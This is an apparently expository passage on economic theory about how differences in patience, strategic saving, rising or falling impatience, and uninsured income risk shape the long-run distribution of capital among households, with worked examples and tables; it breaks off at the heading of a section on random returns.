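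How long this takes depends on the number of households. Near the steady state, with the technology used above, a discount factor of 0.925 and a γ of 1, the gap between households halves in about nine years if there are two of them and in about 2,100 years if there are a thousand. The theorem holds for any finite number of households, but in practice the convergence it describes could happen only among a few.

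### How few patient households the result needs

Whether the less patient keep any capital depends on a simple comparison. Suppose there are two kinds of household with discount rates ρ1 and ρ2, and m of the households are the patient kind, with the lower rate ρ1. With the production function used here, one more unit of capital lowers the return by (1 − s)(r + d)/K, where s is the capital share and d is depreciation. Putting this into the fixed-plan equation shows that the impatient own capital only if

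m(ρ2 − ρ1) < (1 − s)(r + d)

where r is the average discount rate of all households. The left side is the gap in patience multiplied by the number of patient households. The right side measures how sharply the return responds to capital.

In the benchmark, the left side is 3.5% and the right side is 0.64 × 13.1%, or 8.4%, so the impatient household keeps some capital. Raising the capital share shrinks the right side, and the two sides are equal at a share of about 0.73. Above that, the patient household owns everything. The impatient household also loses all its capital if the capital share stays at 0.36 but the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which is 1 in the benchmark, is above 2.4.

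The number of households matters at least as much. The next table keeps the benchmark technology and fixed plans but adds households of each kind in equal numbers.

| Households of each kind | Capital of each impatient household | Impatient households' share of capital | Net return | Consumption of each impatient household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.82 | 29% | 8.1% | 1.36 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 8% | 8.1% | 1.19 |
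| 3 | 0 | 0% | 7.7% | 1.15 |
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 6.8% | 1.20 |
| Price takers | 0 | 0% | 6.4% | 1.22 |

Three patient households are enough to take all the capital. Each still holds back some saving to keep interest rates up, but only a little, because the other two share the benefit. With two patient and two impatient households, the impatient own some capital but consume less than they would if everyone were a price taker, because the patient households' restraint lowers their wages by more than their capital earns. With three of each, the impatient get the lower wage and own no capital, so the restraint only hurts them.

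The number of impatient households matters much less. If one household in a hundred is patient, it ends up with 38% of the capital and the other 99 keep 62%. The return is 9.9%, almost exactly the impatient households' discount rate, because they would save more if the return rose any higher. Each impatient household consumes 1.30 a year, compared with 1.22 if the patient household were a price taker. With three patient households, though, the impatient keep no capital, however many of them there are. This protection is strongest when the fewest households are patient, but it could return if several patient owners coordinated their saving and behaved as one, as competing AI agents might.

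In a linear economy, large savers have no reason to hold back. The return doesn't fall as capital accumulates (R_K is zero), so even a household that owns all the capital can't raise it by saving less. There is also no wage to affect. Large and small owners therefore follow the same saving rule, and the ratio of a patient household's consumption to an impatient one's grows without limit, as it does for price takers with the same γ.

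Pichler and Sorger argue that a rational household never treats its effect on prices as negligible, however many households there are. This is logically correct, but the effect soon becomes too small to change anyone's behaviour. At Becker's steady-state return, an owner of 10% of an economy's capital with a negligible share of the wages would earn about 0.7 percentage points less on its last unit than the market return. For an owner of 0.1%, the difference would be 0.007 points. Pichler and Sorger more convincingly suggest that the "households" could be countries in a world capital market or powerful communities within a country. A country's citizens would still have to save as a bloc, because each alone is a price taker.

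Sorger's 2002 paper also describes a way to keep wealth spread out that doesn't depend on the patient being few. If a government taxes income progressively, there are infinitely many steady states in which every household owns capital. The tax lowers the richer household's return on its last unit of capital, as R_K did for large owners. If capital earns 10% before tax, a household with a discount rate of 6.4% keeps its holdings constant at a marginal tax rate of 36%, and one with a discount rate of 9.9% does so at a rate of 1%. This can work with any number of households, and also in a linear economy.

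### When savers race instead

Sorger's large owners save less because more capital would lower their return. Savers would instead save more if wealth brought them something beyond its return. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) studies an economy in which households expect AI to take over all human work at some unknown date. From that date, AI systems earn the wages that humans earned before. Each household permanently receives a share of this AI labour that depends on how much capital it owns at the time. In the baseline, a household with 10% more capital receives a 10% larger share.

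Until the date arrives, a unit of capital therefore pays its ordinary return plus a chance at a larger share of all future wages. Maresca calls the value of that chance a strategic premium. It rises with the probability that AI arrives next year and with how strongly the allotment favours the rich. Loans don't count towards the allotment, so lenders demand compensation for giving up the premium. As a result, the interest rate on loans rises while the return that firms pay on capital falls. In the other models, these two rates are the same.

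Maresca took the arrival probabilities from two sets of forecasts, one by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The other main assumption is that productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year when AI arrives.

| | Cotra's forecasts | Metaculus forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| One-year interest rate without the race | 3.05% | 3.07% |
| One-year rate, AI labour in proportion to wealth | 9.85% | 16.34% |
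| Thirty-year rate without the race | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| Thirty-year rate, AI labour in proportion to wealth | 12.22% | 12.47% |

Most of the increase in the rate comes from people competing for AI labour at all, so making the allotment favour the rich more strongly adds little. If AI labour is allotted in proportion to the fourth power of wealth, the one-year rate under the Metaculus forecasts rises only to 18.51%.

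Households in the baseline begin by saving about 80% of output, which Maresca concedes is extreme. Without the race, they would save less than usual because they expected to be richer later, and they would run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years. The extra saving puts no household ahead of the others, because all start with the same wealth and make the same choices. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each household has a reason to save more but all would be better off if they agreed not to.

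One published objection is that the saving looks wasteful only because the model fixes the total amount of AI labour. In practice, savings pay for data centres and chips, so more saving could mean more AI labour for everyone, and sooner. Maresca acknowledges that the model leaves out both effects, and says that AI labour could instead be treated as something households accumulate by investing, like other capital. This is a strong objection to the claim that households would be better off saving less. It is a weaker objection to the prediction of high interest rates, which requires only that people expect wealth to buy them a larger share of whatever AI earns. That expectation would have to be widespread, however. Maresca assumes every household shares the beliefs of people who follow AI closely, and most households probably don't.

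Households in the model are too small to affect the capital stock, so none has a reason to save less to keep interest rates up. A very large owner would have that reason, but it would also have a reason to save more to secure AI labour. Which motive was stronger would depend on how likely the owner thought AI's arrival was and how much of the AI labour its extra wealth would secure.

All the households are also equally patient, so Maresca's results don't show whether patient or impatient savers would win the race for AI labour. A patient household would value AI labour more, other things equal, because most of the benefit lies far in the future. But the race would also keep impatient households from spending everything. A household with no savings when AI arrived would receive no AI labour and have no income at all, which Maresca's utility function treats as infinitely bad, so even the most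 impatient household would keep some savings while AI might still arrive. Afterwards its allotment of AI labour would be fixed and would provide income every year like a wage, and nothing would stop it from selling its capital to more patient households.

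## Impatience that rises with wealth

In the models so far, a household's discount rate stays the same as it gets richer. In 1968 the economist Hirofumi Uzawa proposed that the rate might rise with consumption, an assumption called increasing marginal impatience. A patient household then becomes less patient as it gets richer, and eventually stops accumulating. This can leave several households with capital even if they are all price takers and can borrow freely.

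### Where accumulation stops

In Uzawa's formulation, the weight on wellbeing at date t is exp(−D), where D is the sum of the household's discount rates at every date before t. Each rate rises with the household's consumption at that date, so high consumption in one year lowers the weight on all later years. Obstfeld (1989) shows in *Intertemporal Dependence, Impatience, and Dynamics* that when a household plans ahead and takes this into account, its consumption still moves toward the level at which its discount rate equals the return. Below that level the household saves, so its consumption and discount rate both rise. Above it, the household runs down its wealth and becomes more patient.

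Suppose the return is 5% and two households have discount rates of 0.02 + 0.01c and 0.03 + 0.01c, where c is the household's own consumption. At any given level of consumption, the first household is more patient by one percentage point. If the discount rates were constant and differed by that much, the first household would eventually own all the wealth.

| | Household 1 | Household 2 |
|---|---|---|
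| Long-run consumption | 3 | 2 |
| Long-run discount rate | 5% | 5% |
| Long-run wealth if the wage is 1 | 40 | 20 |
| Long-run wealth if the wage is 2.5 | 10 | −10 |

In the long run, each household holds just enough wealth to pay for the consumption its wage doesn't cover. If the wage is 2.5, household 2 ends up consuming less than its wage and pays the difference as interest on a debt of 10. *A Simple Dynamic General Equilibrium Model* (Epstein, 1987) allows such debts. The mechanism therefore guarantees household 2 some consumption, but not necessarily any capital. If households couldn't borrow, household 2 would own nothing and consume its wage.

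Starting fortunes don't affect any number in the table. *An Equilibrium Model of Wealth Distribution* (Wang, 2006) derives an exact saving rule for discount rates that change linearly with consumption, from which one can calculate how soon starting fortunes stop mattering. A household spends r + k/a a year out of each extra unit of wealth, where k is the rise in its discount rate per unit of consumption, 0.01 in the example, and a is the rate at which marginal utility falls per unit of consumption. Setting a to 0.4 matches a γ of 1 at a consumption of 2.5. The household then spends 7.5% of any extra wealth each year but earns only 5% on it, so the extra wealth shrinks by 2.5% a year. If the two households started with each other's long-run fortunes, 20 for household 1 and 40 for household 2, they would be equally rich after 28 years and 90% of the way to their own long-run fortunes after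 92.

### How strongly impatience must rise

The example took the return as given. In a closed economy, the return depends on what all the households want, and a slight rise in impatience may not be enough to stop one household from ending up with everything. Stokey and Lucas (1984), in *Optimal growth with many consumers*, studied the simplest closed case, in which two households trade a fixed supply of goods. Suppose that supply is 5 a year. If household 1 consumed all of it, its discount rate would be 0.02 + 5k, while household 2, consuming nothing, would have a rate of 0.03. Household 2 keeps some consumption in the long run only if household 1's rate is higher.

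With a k of 0.01, household 1's rate would be 7%, and household 2 ends up with 40% of consumption. With a k of 0.003, household 1's rate would be 3.5%, and household 2 ends up with 17%. At 0.002 or below, household 2 loses everything, just as it would if discount rates were constant.

The protection therefore depends on how impatient the richest household becomes. Epstein shows that the steady state can be stable only if impatience rises with consumption for every household except at most one. That household could still end up with all the wealth. If a third household had a discount rate of 2% at every level of consumption, the long-run return would be 2% and the other two would end up with nothing. If its rate were always 4%, the other two would still consume 2 and 1.

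### Epstein's case for the assumption

Epstein offers three arguments for assuming rising impatience. One is that if impatience falls with consumption, steady states can be unstable even in an economy with a single household. According to Epstein, this is the only apparent justification for the assumption in Uzawa's work or in Stokey and Lucas's. The argument gives economists a reason to want the assumption, but it is not evidence that people become more impatient as they consume more, and Epstein concedes that the assumption's empirical validity "remains to be investigated". The argument also counts against falling impatience but not constant impatience, because Mitra and Sorger proved that an economy with constant discount rates reaches its steady state.

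Epstein also argues from introspection that people who expect to consume more in the future should give more weight to consuming now. This may sound right only because an extra dollar is worth less to someone who is richer, which γ already accounts for. But the assumption also applies to two people who consume the same amount this year and next, one of whom will be much richer in thirty years. It requires that person to be less willing to put off spending a dollar from this year to next. It is hard to see why that would be so, and introspection doesn't help much.

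The third argument concerns risk. In one gamble, a coin toss gives a household either two good years or two bad years. In the other, the household gets one good year and one bad year, and the toss decides their order. Each year has the same odds in both gambles, so a household with a constant discount rate is indifferent between them. A household whose impatience rises with consumption prefers the second gamble, because a good second year then always follows a bad year, and the household discounts the future less after a bad year. Epstein cites a proof that this preference is equivalent to increasing marginal impatience. This is the best of the three arguments, since most people probably would choose the second gamble and researchers could test whether they do. But the equivalence holds only if the same utility function governs choices about both risk and saving. People might dislike the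 first gamble only because two bad years in a row are dangerous, which would tell us little about how patient they would be if they were rich.

Obstfeld adds that with rising impatience, consuming more at one date makes later consumption less valuable, as a large lunch does for dinner. Habits have the opposite effect, but he thinks they matter more for particular goods than for consumption in general. He notes that the argument is most attractive when the dates are close together. It is weaker for the long-run distribution of wealth, where the relevant dates are decades or generations apart.

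### If the poor are the more impatient

Irving Fisher argued in 1930 that poverty makes people impatient, because putting off consumption is a greater sacrifice for someone with a lower income. According to Obstfeld, the economist Tjalling Koopmans suggested that most economists would agree with Fisher if they consulted their own intuitions. In their 1989 textbook, Olivier Blanchard and Stanley Fischer warned that Uzawa's preferences were "not recommended for general use".

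The available evidence also mostly supports Fisher's view. *Inequality and Catching-Up Under Decreasing Marginal Impatience* (Iwasa and Zhao, 2020) cites studies by Emily Lawrance in 1991 and by John Warner and Saul Pleeter in 2001, which found lower discount rates among more educated households. It also cites a 2016 study by Thomas Dohmen and colleagues, in which differences in patience accounted for a substantial part of the differences in development between countries.

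These correlations don't show that wealth makes people patient. In Ramsey's theory patient people become rich, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody's discount rate changed. A poor household that can't borrow may also turn down a good return because it needs the money now, and so look more impatient than it is. The findings still fit poorly with Uzawa's assumption, which implies that rich and poor have the same discount rate in the long run, like the two households in the table, and that people still building wealth are more patient than those who have finished.

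If impatience falls with wealth, households move away from the stopping point. Suppose every household has a discount rate of 0.08 − 0.01c, a wage of 1 and a return of 5%. (In a full model the rate would level off before reaching zero.) A household with 40 units of wealth consumes 3, has a discount rate of 5% and keeps its wealth constant. One with 45 units saves, which makes it more patient, so it saves more. One with 35 spends its capital and becomes less patient, until it reaches its borrowing limit. In Wang's saving rule, k is now negative, so a household spends less than the interest on each extra unit of wealth, and inequality grows without limit.

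Starting wealth can then matter more than natural patience. A household with a rate of 0.09 − 0.01c is less patient at every level of consumption, and its dividing line is at 60 units. If it started with 70 units, it would still pull away from the household that started with 35.

In a closed economy, accumulation lowers the return, but Iwasa and Zhao conclude that if otherwise identical households start with unequal holdings, the economy still won't reach a steady state in which all of them own capital. Whole economies can diverge as well. *Strategic Growth with Recursive Preferences* (Alcalá, Tohmé and Dabús, 2016) describes work by the economist Rolf Mantel in which a country can have several stable steady states, and a country that starts poor can remain in a poverty trap.

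Iwasa and Zhao find that when fewer people own the capital, each owner is richer and hence more patient, so the economy accumulates more capital and pays higher wages. Workers who own nothing can end up better off than if everyone owned an equal share. Taxing capital income to help the poor can lower their income if the rich are few enough. But these results compare steady states and assume that the poor can't save. They also depend on wealth causing patience, which the studies Iwasa and Zhao cite don't establish.

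In the model of Alcalá and colleagues, two agents both keep capital even though each becomes more patient as it consumes more. Each receives a fixed, enforceable share of total output, regardless of how much of the capital it supplied. This rule, rather than the less patient agent's preferences, prevents that agent from losing its income by saving too little.

### Why steady growth undoes the mechanism

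Rising impatience stops a household from accumulating once its consumption reaches a certain level, which is a problem in an economy where consumption keeps growing. In the first example, household 1 has a discount rate of 5% when it consumes 3. The rate would rise to 8% if its consumption doubled, and to 14% if it doubled again. The household would keep saving only if the return kept rising too. But the economist Nicholas Kaldor observed in 1961 that industrial economies grow with a stable capital share and a stable ratio of capital to output, which together imply a stable return.

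Farmer and Lahiri (2003), in *Recursive Preferences and Balanced Growth*, prove that steady growth is incompatible with impatience that rises with wealth. For a household's consumption to grow at a constant rate while the return stays constant, its discount rate may depend on how fast its consumption grows, but not on how much it consumes. For two households' consumption to grow at the same rate, their discount rates must also be equal. Otherwise, the more patient household ends up with all the wealth, as it does with ordinary constant discounting.

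Rising impatience can still block dominance in a linear economy, but it does so by ending growth. With a return fixed at 5%, the two households in the first example settle permanently at consumption levels of 3 and 2. Growth could continue if their discount rates rose at first and then levelled off at, say, 3% and 4%. But once both households were rich, their rates would be nearly constant, and with a γ of 1 the more patient household's consumption would grow relative to the other's by about 1% a year. That household would come to dominate, however steeply its discount rate had risen earlier.

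Farmer and Lahiri fix this by letting a household's impatience depend on its position relative to others. Suppose the discount rates of households 1 and 2 are 0.02 + 0.02x and 0.03 + 0.02x, where x is each household's own consumption divided by the average of the two. Suppose also that each household takes its current discount rate as given when it plans, which keeps the saving rule exact. The rates are equal, at 4.5%, when household 1 consumes 1.25 times the average and household 2 consumes 0.75 times the average. With a return of 6.5% and a γ of 1, both households' consumption then grows by 2% a year forever, and household 2 keeps 37.5% of the total. If household 1 moved further ahead, it would become more impatient and its share would fall back.

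In Farmer and Lahiri's two examples, countries compare themselves with world wealth. In one, a linear economy, a country that starts poor invests more of its capital and grows faster than the world until it reaches its long-run position, while one that starts rich grows more slowly. This version keeps any one country from dominating while still allowing growth. Farmer and Lahiri prove that a steady growth path exists for two agents if their discount rates are equal at some pair of relative positions, but they show convergence only near that path and only in their two examples.

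It is harder to explain why being ahead of others would make people impatient, since those who care about their rank might just as easily save more to protect it.

### Wealth as an end in itself

Fisher also listed reasons to hold wealth other than spending it later, including social standing, power and "the mere miserly sense of possession". In the saving rule, these motives are the bonus b added to the return, so consumption is constant when r + b equals the discount rate. In *Resolving New Keynesian Anomalies with Wealth in the Utility Function*, Michaillat and Saez (2019) apply this condition to an economy in which people value wealth for status. Their households are identical, so the model doesn't show who would end up with the wealth, which depends on whether b rises or falls as a fortune grows.

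Ma and Toda (2026), in *Wealth Preferences and the Upper Tail of Consumption*, compare how quickly the value of an additional unit of consumption or wealth falls as people have more of it. A 1% rise in consumption lowers the value of another unit of consumption by γ%, and a 1% rise in wealth lowers the value of another unit of wealth by δ%. If consumption rises in proportion to wealth, b rises with wealth when δ is below γ and falls when δ is above γ.

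Suppose δ is 0.5 and γ is 1, the return is 3%, and a household with no wage has a discount rate of 4%. If b is 1% at a wealth of 100, the household can keep its wealth at that level. With more than 100 it accumulates without end, and with less it gradually spends what it has. The wealth level of 100 is the same kind of dividing line as with falling impatience, although the household's discount rate never changes.

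A taste for wealth that fades faster than the taste for consumption has the opposite effect. If δ is 2, the bonus b halves when wealth doubles. At a return of 3%, two households with the same taste for wealth but discount rates of 4% and 5% need bonuses of 1% and 2% to keep their wealth constant. Both therefore keep some wealth, and the more patient one ends up with exactly twice as much as the other, whatever they started with. In a growing economy this protection would wear off, because b approaches zero as both become rich.

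The evidence favours the case in which δ is below γ. Ma and Toda prove that very rich households then consume in proportion to wealth raised to the power δ/γ. If δ/γ is 0.5, for example, a household with a hundred times the wealth of another consumes only ten times as much. In the data, too, consumption is less concentrated at the top than wealth is. Ma and Toda used this pattern to calibrate δ/γ, so it doesn't test their model. The wealth distribution is a better test because they didn't fit the model to it. Adding the taste for wealth lowers the model's Pareto exponent from 2.9 to 1.4, and a lower exponent means that the richest hold more. The model still understates the share of the top 1%.

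Saving rates are also evidence against the idea that impatience rises strongly with wealth, since the richest households should then be running down their fortunes. *A Theory of Saving under Risk Preference Dynamics* (2025) cites an estimate that the wealthiest 1% of American households have raised their saving from about 43% to over 54% of disposable income since the 1980s, while everyone else's saving rate has fallen. Some of the wealthiest households may be saving a temporary windfall, but Wang acknowledges that the high saving of the rich conflicts with models of this kind.

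A taste for wealth affects the distribution of capital more than the distribution of consumption. Rich households that value wealth for its own sake may come to own most of the capital, but they consume an ever-smaller fraction of what they own.

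## Income risk that cannot be insured

The impatient households in Becker's model can safely run down all their capital because they know that next year's wage will arrive. Most workers can't be sure of that because they may fall ill or lose their jobs, and hardly anyone can buy full insurance against a fall in pay. People facing this risk save more than the saving rule implies. This precautionary saving keeps some capital in the hands of less patient households and stops the most patient from accumulating everything.

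### Why risk makes people save

Suppose a household has a γ of 1, so its marginal utility is 1/c. If it is sure to consume 1 next year, an extra dollar then will be worth 1 to it. If it will instead consume either 0.5 or 1.5 with equal odds, the dollar will be worth 2 in the bad case and 0.67 in the good one, or 1.33 on average. The risk makes saving a third more valuable without changing expected consumption, so the household may save even when the return is below its discount rate. As its savings grow, a bad year cuts its consumption by less, and its reason to save weakens. It stops saving once the remaining gain in safety just offsets its impatience.

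One simple case has an exact solution. A household earns a constant wage, but each year there is a probability q that it loses the wage permanently and has to live off its savings. It has a γ of 1 and can't borrow or buy insurance. After losing its wage, it would spend the fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of its wealth each year. While it works and its savings are constant, it consumes its wage plus the interest. It has nothing to gain from shifting a dollar between this year and next only if its savings, in years of wages, equal

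q(1 + ρ) / ((ρ − r)(ρ + q))

The table applies this formula to the two discount factors used earlier, 0.94 and 0.91, with a 2% yearly chance of losing the wage.

| Net return | Reserve of the patient household, in years of wages | Reserve of the impatient household |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7.5 | 2.7 |
| 5% | 18.4 | 3.8 |
| 6% | 66 | 4.8 |
| 6.3% | 306 | 5.1 |
| 6.38% | no limit | 5.3 |

A return of 6.38% equals the patient household's discount rate. At that return, the household in Becker's model would be content to hold any constant amount of capital, but a household facing income risk would want to keep saving however much it already held.

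### Why the return settles below every discount rate

Truman Bewley studied economies with no production or borrowing, in which nobody can insure their income. Mark Huggett let households borrow from one another in a 1993 model, and S. Rao Aiyagari added firms that use households' savings as capital. These economies contain so many households that individual luck averages out. Each household's wealth keeps changing, but the return, the wage and the overall spread of wealth stay the same. Economists call this unchanging spread a stationary distribution.

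Most of this work assumed that all households were equally patient. Miao (2002), in *Stationary Equilibria of Economies with a Continuum of Heterogeneous Consumers*, allowed them to differ in patience, attitudes to risk and the risks they face. He proved that in any stationary equilibrium the return is below the discount rate of even the most patient household, if borrowing limits are tight enough that a household can keep paying its interest in the worst years.

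If the return equalled a household's discount rate, the household would save until its marginal utility today was at least as high as the marginal utility it expected tomorrow. By a standard theorem of probability, a quantity that is never negative and never expected to rise must eventually approach a limit. For marginal utility, that limit can't be positive, because consumption would then have to level off while income kept fluctuating, and a long enough run of bad years would exhaust any finite reserve. Marginal utility must therefore approach zero, which means consumption and wealth grow without limit. An economy with finite capital can't supply unlimited wealth, so the extra saving pushes the return below the household's discount rate.

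Unlike in Becker's steady state, the return on capital is too low for anyone to hold it for its yield alone, and households hold it mainly to protect themselves against low income. Miao shows that each household's wealth then has a finite ceiling. More patient households have higher ceilings, so only they can hold the largest fortunes. Income risk therefore prevents the most patient households from owning all the capital whenever less patient households also keep a reserve.

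A tighter borrowing limit leaves the return and the capital stock unchanged in Becker's model, but in Miao's it lowers the return and raises total savings, because people who can't borrow in a bad year need more savings of their own.

Uninsured income risk probably has a small effect on total saving. Aiyagari (1993), in *Uninsured Idiosyncratic Risk and Aggregate Saving*, calculated that precautionary saving raises the economy's saving rate by less than three percentage points for plausible risks. According to a published summary of the paper, the increase is 7 to 14 points if earnings vary a lot and bad spells last long. A small rise in total saving can still accompany a large change in who owns the capital.

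### How much capital the less patient keep

Suppose half the workers have a discount factor of 0.94 and the other half 0.91, firms use the same technology as before, and every worker has built up the full reserve. This rough calculation leaves out workers who have already lost their wages. With a 2% chance of losing the wage, the return settles at 3.8%. Each patient worker owns capital worth 9.8 years' wages and each impatient worker 3.0, so the impatient hold 24% of the capital.

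If only one household in a hundred is patient, the return is 5.9%. Each patient household owns wealth equal to about 55 years' wages, twelve times as much as any other household. Together, patient households hold 11% of the capital, rather than all of it as in Becker's model. Income risk lets less patient households keep some wealth even when many households are patient, whereas the restraint of large savers no longer does so once there are three or more patient households.

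A 2% yearly chance of permanent destitution is harsher than the risk most workers face. In the example, it raises gross saving from 16% to 20% of output, a larger rise than Aiyagari estimates for plausible risks. Under milder risk, the impatient would keep less wealth, and some would keep none. Miao's condition for a household never to save is that it would rather spend everything even in its best year and with no savings.

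Suppose the wage is 1 in nine years out of ten and 0.5 in the tenth, γ is 1 and the return is 5%. For a household with no savings, an extra dollar is worth twice as much in a bad year as in a good one. Before discounting, an extra dollar next year is therefore worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 on average, and a dollar saved with interest is worth 1.155. A household with a discount rate above 15.5% thus saves nothing even in a good year. If the bad wage were 0.1, only a household with a discount rate above about 100% would never save. Less patient households are therefore sure to hold capital only if their worst years are bad enough.

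If income can fall to zero, even the most impatient household always keeps some savings, because consuming nothing would be infinitely bad for it. Carroll and Shanker (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving*, show that this holds however unlikely a year without income is. But the amount saved for this reason approaches zero as that probability does, and in the limit the household behaves as if it had an ordinary wage and could not borrow.

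### Reserves when wages grow

A reserve of three years' wages means more dollars if wages rise. Carroll and Shanker therefore divide a household's resources (its savings plus its current income) by its permanent income, the wage it earns in a normal year. The target reserve is the ratio that the household expects to remain unchanged next year. The ratio tends to rise when it is below the target, because caution is stronger than impatience, and to fall when it is above the target, because impatience is stronger.

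A target requires the household to be impatient relative to the growth of its wage. Carroll and Shanker call this growth impatience:

(β(1 + r))^(1/γ) < 1 + g

where g is the expected growth rate of the permanent wage. The left side is the factor by which consumption would grow each year without risk. In terms of the saving rule, the condition is roughly that (r − ρ)/γ is less than g. With a γ of 1 and wages growing by 2% a year, a household with a discount rate of 3% satisfies it at any return below about 5%. The return can therefore be above the household's discount rate, as long as the household's wage grows fast enough to keep up with its wealth.

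If wages also take permanent jumps up or down, this condition guarantees a stable ratio of wealth to wages only for the population as a whole. A target ratio for each household requires a stricter version, in which the left side is multiplied by the average of 1/ψ, where ψ is the factor by which luck changes the wage. If ψ is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal odds, this average is about 1.01, so riskless consumption growth must be about one percentage point lower than wage growth. A permanent wage drop raises a household's savings relative to its wage, and such drops can keep its expected ratio rising forever. They matter less for the population's ratio because households whose wages have dropped account for a smaller part of total income. Both results also require conditions that keep lifetime utility finite and stop the household from putting off consumption forever.

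A household's target reserve grows with its wages, so patient and impatient households can hold different multiples of their wages indefinitely while both get richer. Impatience that rises as a household gets richer would instead limit its wealth in dollars, which is incompatible with steady growth.

### Small differences in patience, large differences in wealth

If all households are equally patient, income risk alone produces far less wealth inequality than the data show. According to *An Impossibility Theorem for Wealth in Heterogeneous-agent Models with Limited Heterogeneity*, the Gini coefficient for wealth is 0.32 in Aiyagari's model, compared with about 0.8 in the data. Economists have therefore added differences in patience and asked how large those differences must be to reproduce the observed distribution of wealth.

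In 1998, Per Krusell and Anthony Smith modelled households that differ in patience and face income risk they cannot insure. In a later version of their model where all households are equally patient, the richest 1% own only 3% of wealth. They then gave each household one of three quarterly discount factors, 0.9858, 0.9894 or 0.9930, which correspond to discount rates of about 5.9%, 4.4% and 2.8% a year. This brought the wealth shares of the richest households much closer to the data, although the top 20% held almost all wealth. A household's discount factor could also change over time, to represent heirs who are more or less patient than their parents. No family stays patient forever, which limits accumulation independently of income risk.

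In *The distribution of wealth and the marginal propensity to consume*, Carroll, Slacalek and colleagues (2017) instead fixed each household's patience for life. Households can't borrow, and their wages face permanent and temporary shocks. In any quarter, 7% are unemployed and receive about 15% of their normal pay. Every household has a 0.625% chance of dying each quarter, which gives an average working life of 40 years, and survivors receive the wealth of the dead in proportion to what they already own.

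When all households are equally patient, the top 1% own about 10% of wealth, compared with about a third in American surveys. The Gini coefficient for wealth is about 0.5, almost the same as for permanent income, because all households aim for the same ratio of wealth to income.

Carroll and colleagues then divided households into seven equal groups with evenly spaced discount factors. They chose the average and the spread so that the model matched the economy's ratio of capital to output and came as close as possible to the wealth shares of the richest 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The best fit spreads the quarterly factors over 0.9867 ± 0.0067, which gives the seven groups discount rates of between about 3% and 8% a year. Letting the discount factors differ reduced the combined error in the four shares from almost 40 percentage points to about 2. The model also came reasonably close to the shares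 of the top 10% and top 1%, which they hadn't tried to match.

Carroll and colleagues call this spread modest because studies of people's choices have produced yearly discount factors anywhere from 0 to slightly above 1. It is less modest by the standards of the Ramsey conjecture, since with complete markets and a γ of 1, a gap of five points leads to near-total dominance by the most patient in less than two centuries. The required spread more than doubles if γ is 2, and it rises to ± 0.0182 if households have a realistic career and retirement. Carroll and colleagues say that their discount factors also stand in for other differences, including age, optimism and attitudes to risk. Their result shows that differences in patience could account for much of wealth inequality, but it doesn't measure how much people's patience differs.

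The less patient hold very little in this model. It matches survey data in which the poorest 60% of households own about 2–3% of all wealth. With so little in reserve, the fifth of households with the least wealth relative to their income would spend about half of an unexpected payment within a year, while the fifth with the most would spend about 6%.

In Carroll and colleagues' model, death provides some of the limit on patient households' wealth that income risk provides in Miao's model. The return is about 4.1% a year, and the two most patient groups have discount rates of about 3.1% and 3.9%. If these households lived forever, they would accumulate without limit at that return. Instead, they die before their fortunes get very large, and newcomers start with nothing but their wages. The model's good fit is therefore evidence for a combination of income risk, differences in patience and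 death, and it can't show how well income risk alone would restrain the patient.

### Fortunes too large for income risk to explain

At the very top, the wealth distribution that income risk produces differs from the data, as Pareto exponents show. Of the people above a high threshold, about one in 32 are also above a threshold ten times higher if the exponent is 1.5, but only about one in 316 if it is 2.5. *An Impossibility Theorem* cites estimates of about 1.5 for wealth and 2 to 3 for income, so enormous fortunes are more common than enormous incomes.

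The theorem is that income risk can't make the Pareto exponent of wealth lower than that of income if households live forever, have constant discount factors and earn a riskless return on their savings. If income is bounded, so is wealth. The result still holds if households differ in patience, because the proof applies to each type separately. It also allows for almost any pattern of income risk, and for any utility function whose γ stays bounded as people get richer.

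The proof starts from the result that the return is below every household's discount rate. A very rich household pays for nearly all its consumption out of capital, so the risk to its wage hardly matters. It therefore follows the saving rule almost exactly, which at such a return means spending more than its interest. Above some level of wealth, its wealth next year is at most a fixed fraction of its current wealth, plus its new income. With a return of 5%, a discount rate of 6% and a γ of 1, the fraction is about 0.99, and half of any windfall is gone after 73 years. A fortune can then be no more than a sum of past incomes, with older incomes counting for less, and the distribution of such a sum can't have a heavier tail than the distribution of incomes.

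The theorem concerns only the extreme top of the wealth distribution. Wealth can still be more unequal than income overall, as in the example where 1% of households own 11% of the capital although all workers earn the same wage. In 2003, Ana Castañeda, Javier Díaz-Giménez and José-Víctor Ríos-Rull matched key facts about both income and wealth by choosing the income risk to fit them. But Carroll and colleagues object that the model is unrealistic because its richest households face a roughly 10% chance of a very bad and lasting loss of income. The largest fortunes in the model are also bounded, because incomes are bounded.

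The theorem implies that the same shrinking of large fortunes both limits the wealth of the most patient agents in Miao's model and makes the model fail to match the top of the wealth distribution. Real fortunes evidently can grow faster than the model allows, whether because investments are risky, patience changes, or people die and new ones arrive. Income risk therefore better explains why ordinary households keep some savings than what limits the wealth of the very rich.

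### Better insurance and smaller wages

Income risk preserves the capital of the less patient only while they have wages to lose. The next table uses the earlier economy in which half the workers are patient, and varies the capital share and the chance of losing the wage.

| Yearly chance of losing the wage | Capital share | Net return | Impatient household's reserve, in years of wages | Impatient households' share of capital |
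|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36% | 3.8% | 3.0 | 24% |
| 0.2% | 36% | 6.0% | 0.6 | 6% |
| 0.02% | 36% | 6.3% | 0.06 | 0.6% |
| 2% | 60% | 5.4% | 4.1 | 14% |
| 2% | 90% | 6.2% | 5.0 | 3% |

Better insurance has much the same effect as a lower chance of losing the wage. As the risk disappears, the return approaches the lowest discount rate, the impatient spend their reserves, and the economy approaches Becker's steady state. The impatient households in the first row own more capital because they might become destitute, and they would gladly give up much of it for security. Their share of capital is therefore a poor measure of how well off they are, and its fall is not a good argument against insurance.

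A higher capital share is worse for the impatient. They hold a reserve worth slightly more years of wages, because the return is higher, but wages are a smaller part of the economy. The patient own nearly all the additional capital. At a capital share of 90%, the impatient hold 3% of the capital and receive half of all wages, which make up 10% of output. Carroll and Shanker make a similar point about a single household, whose precautionary motive becomes negligible as the share of its spending paid for by wages approaches zero.

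## Random returns and luck in investment

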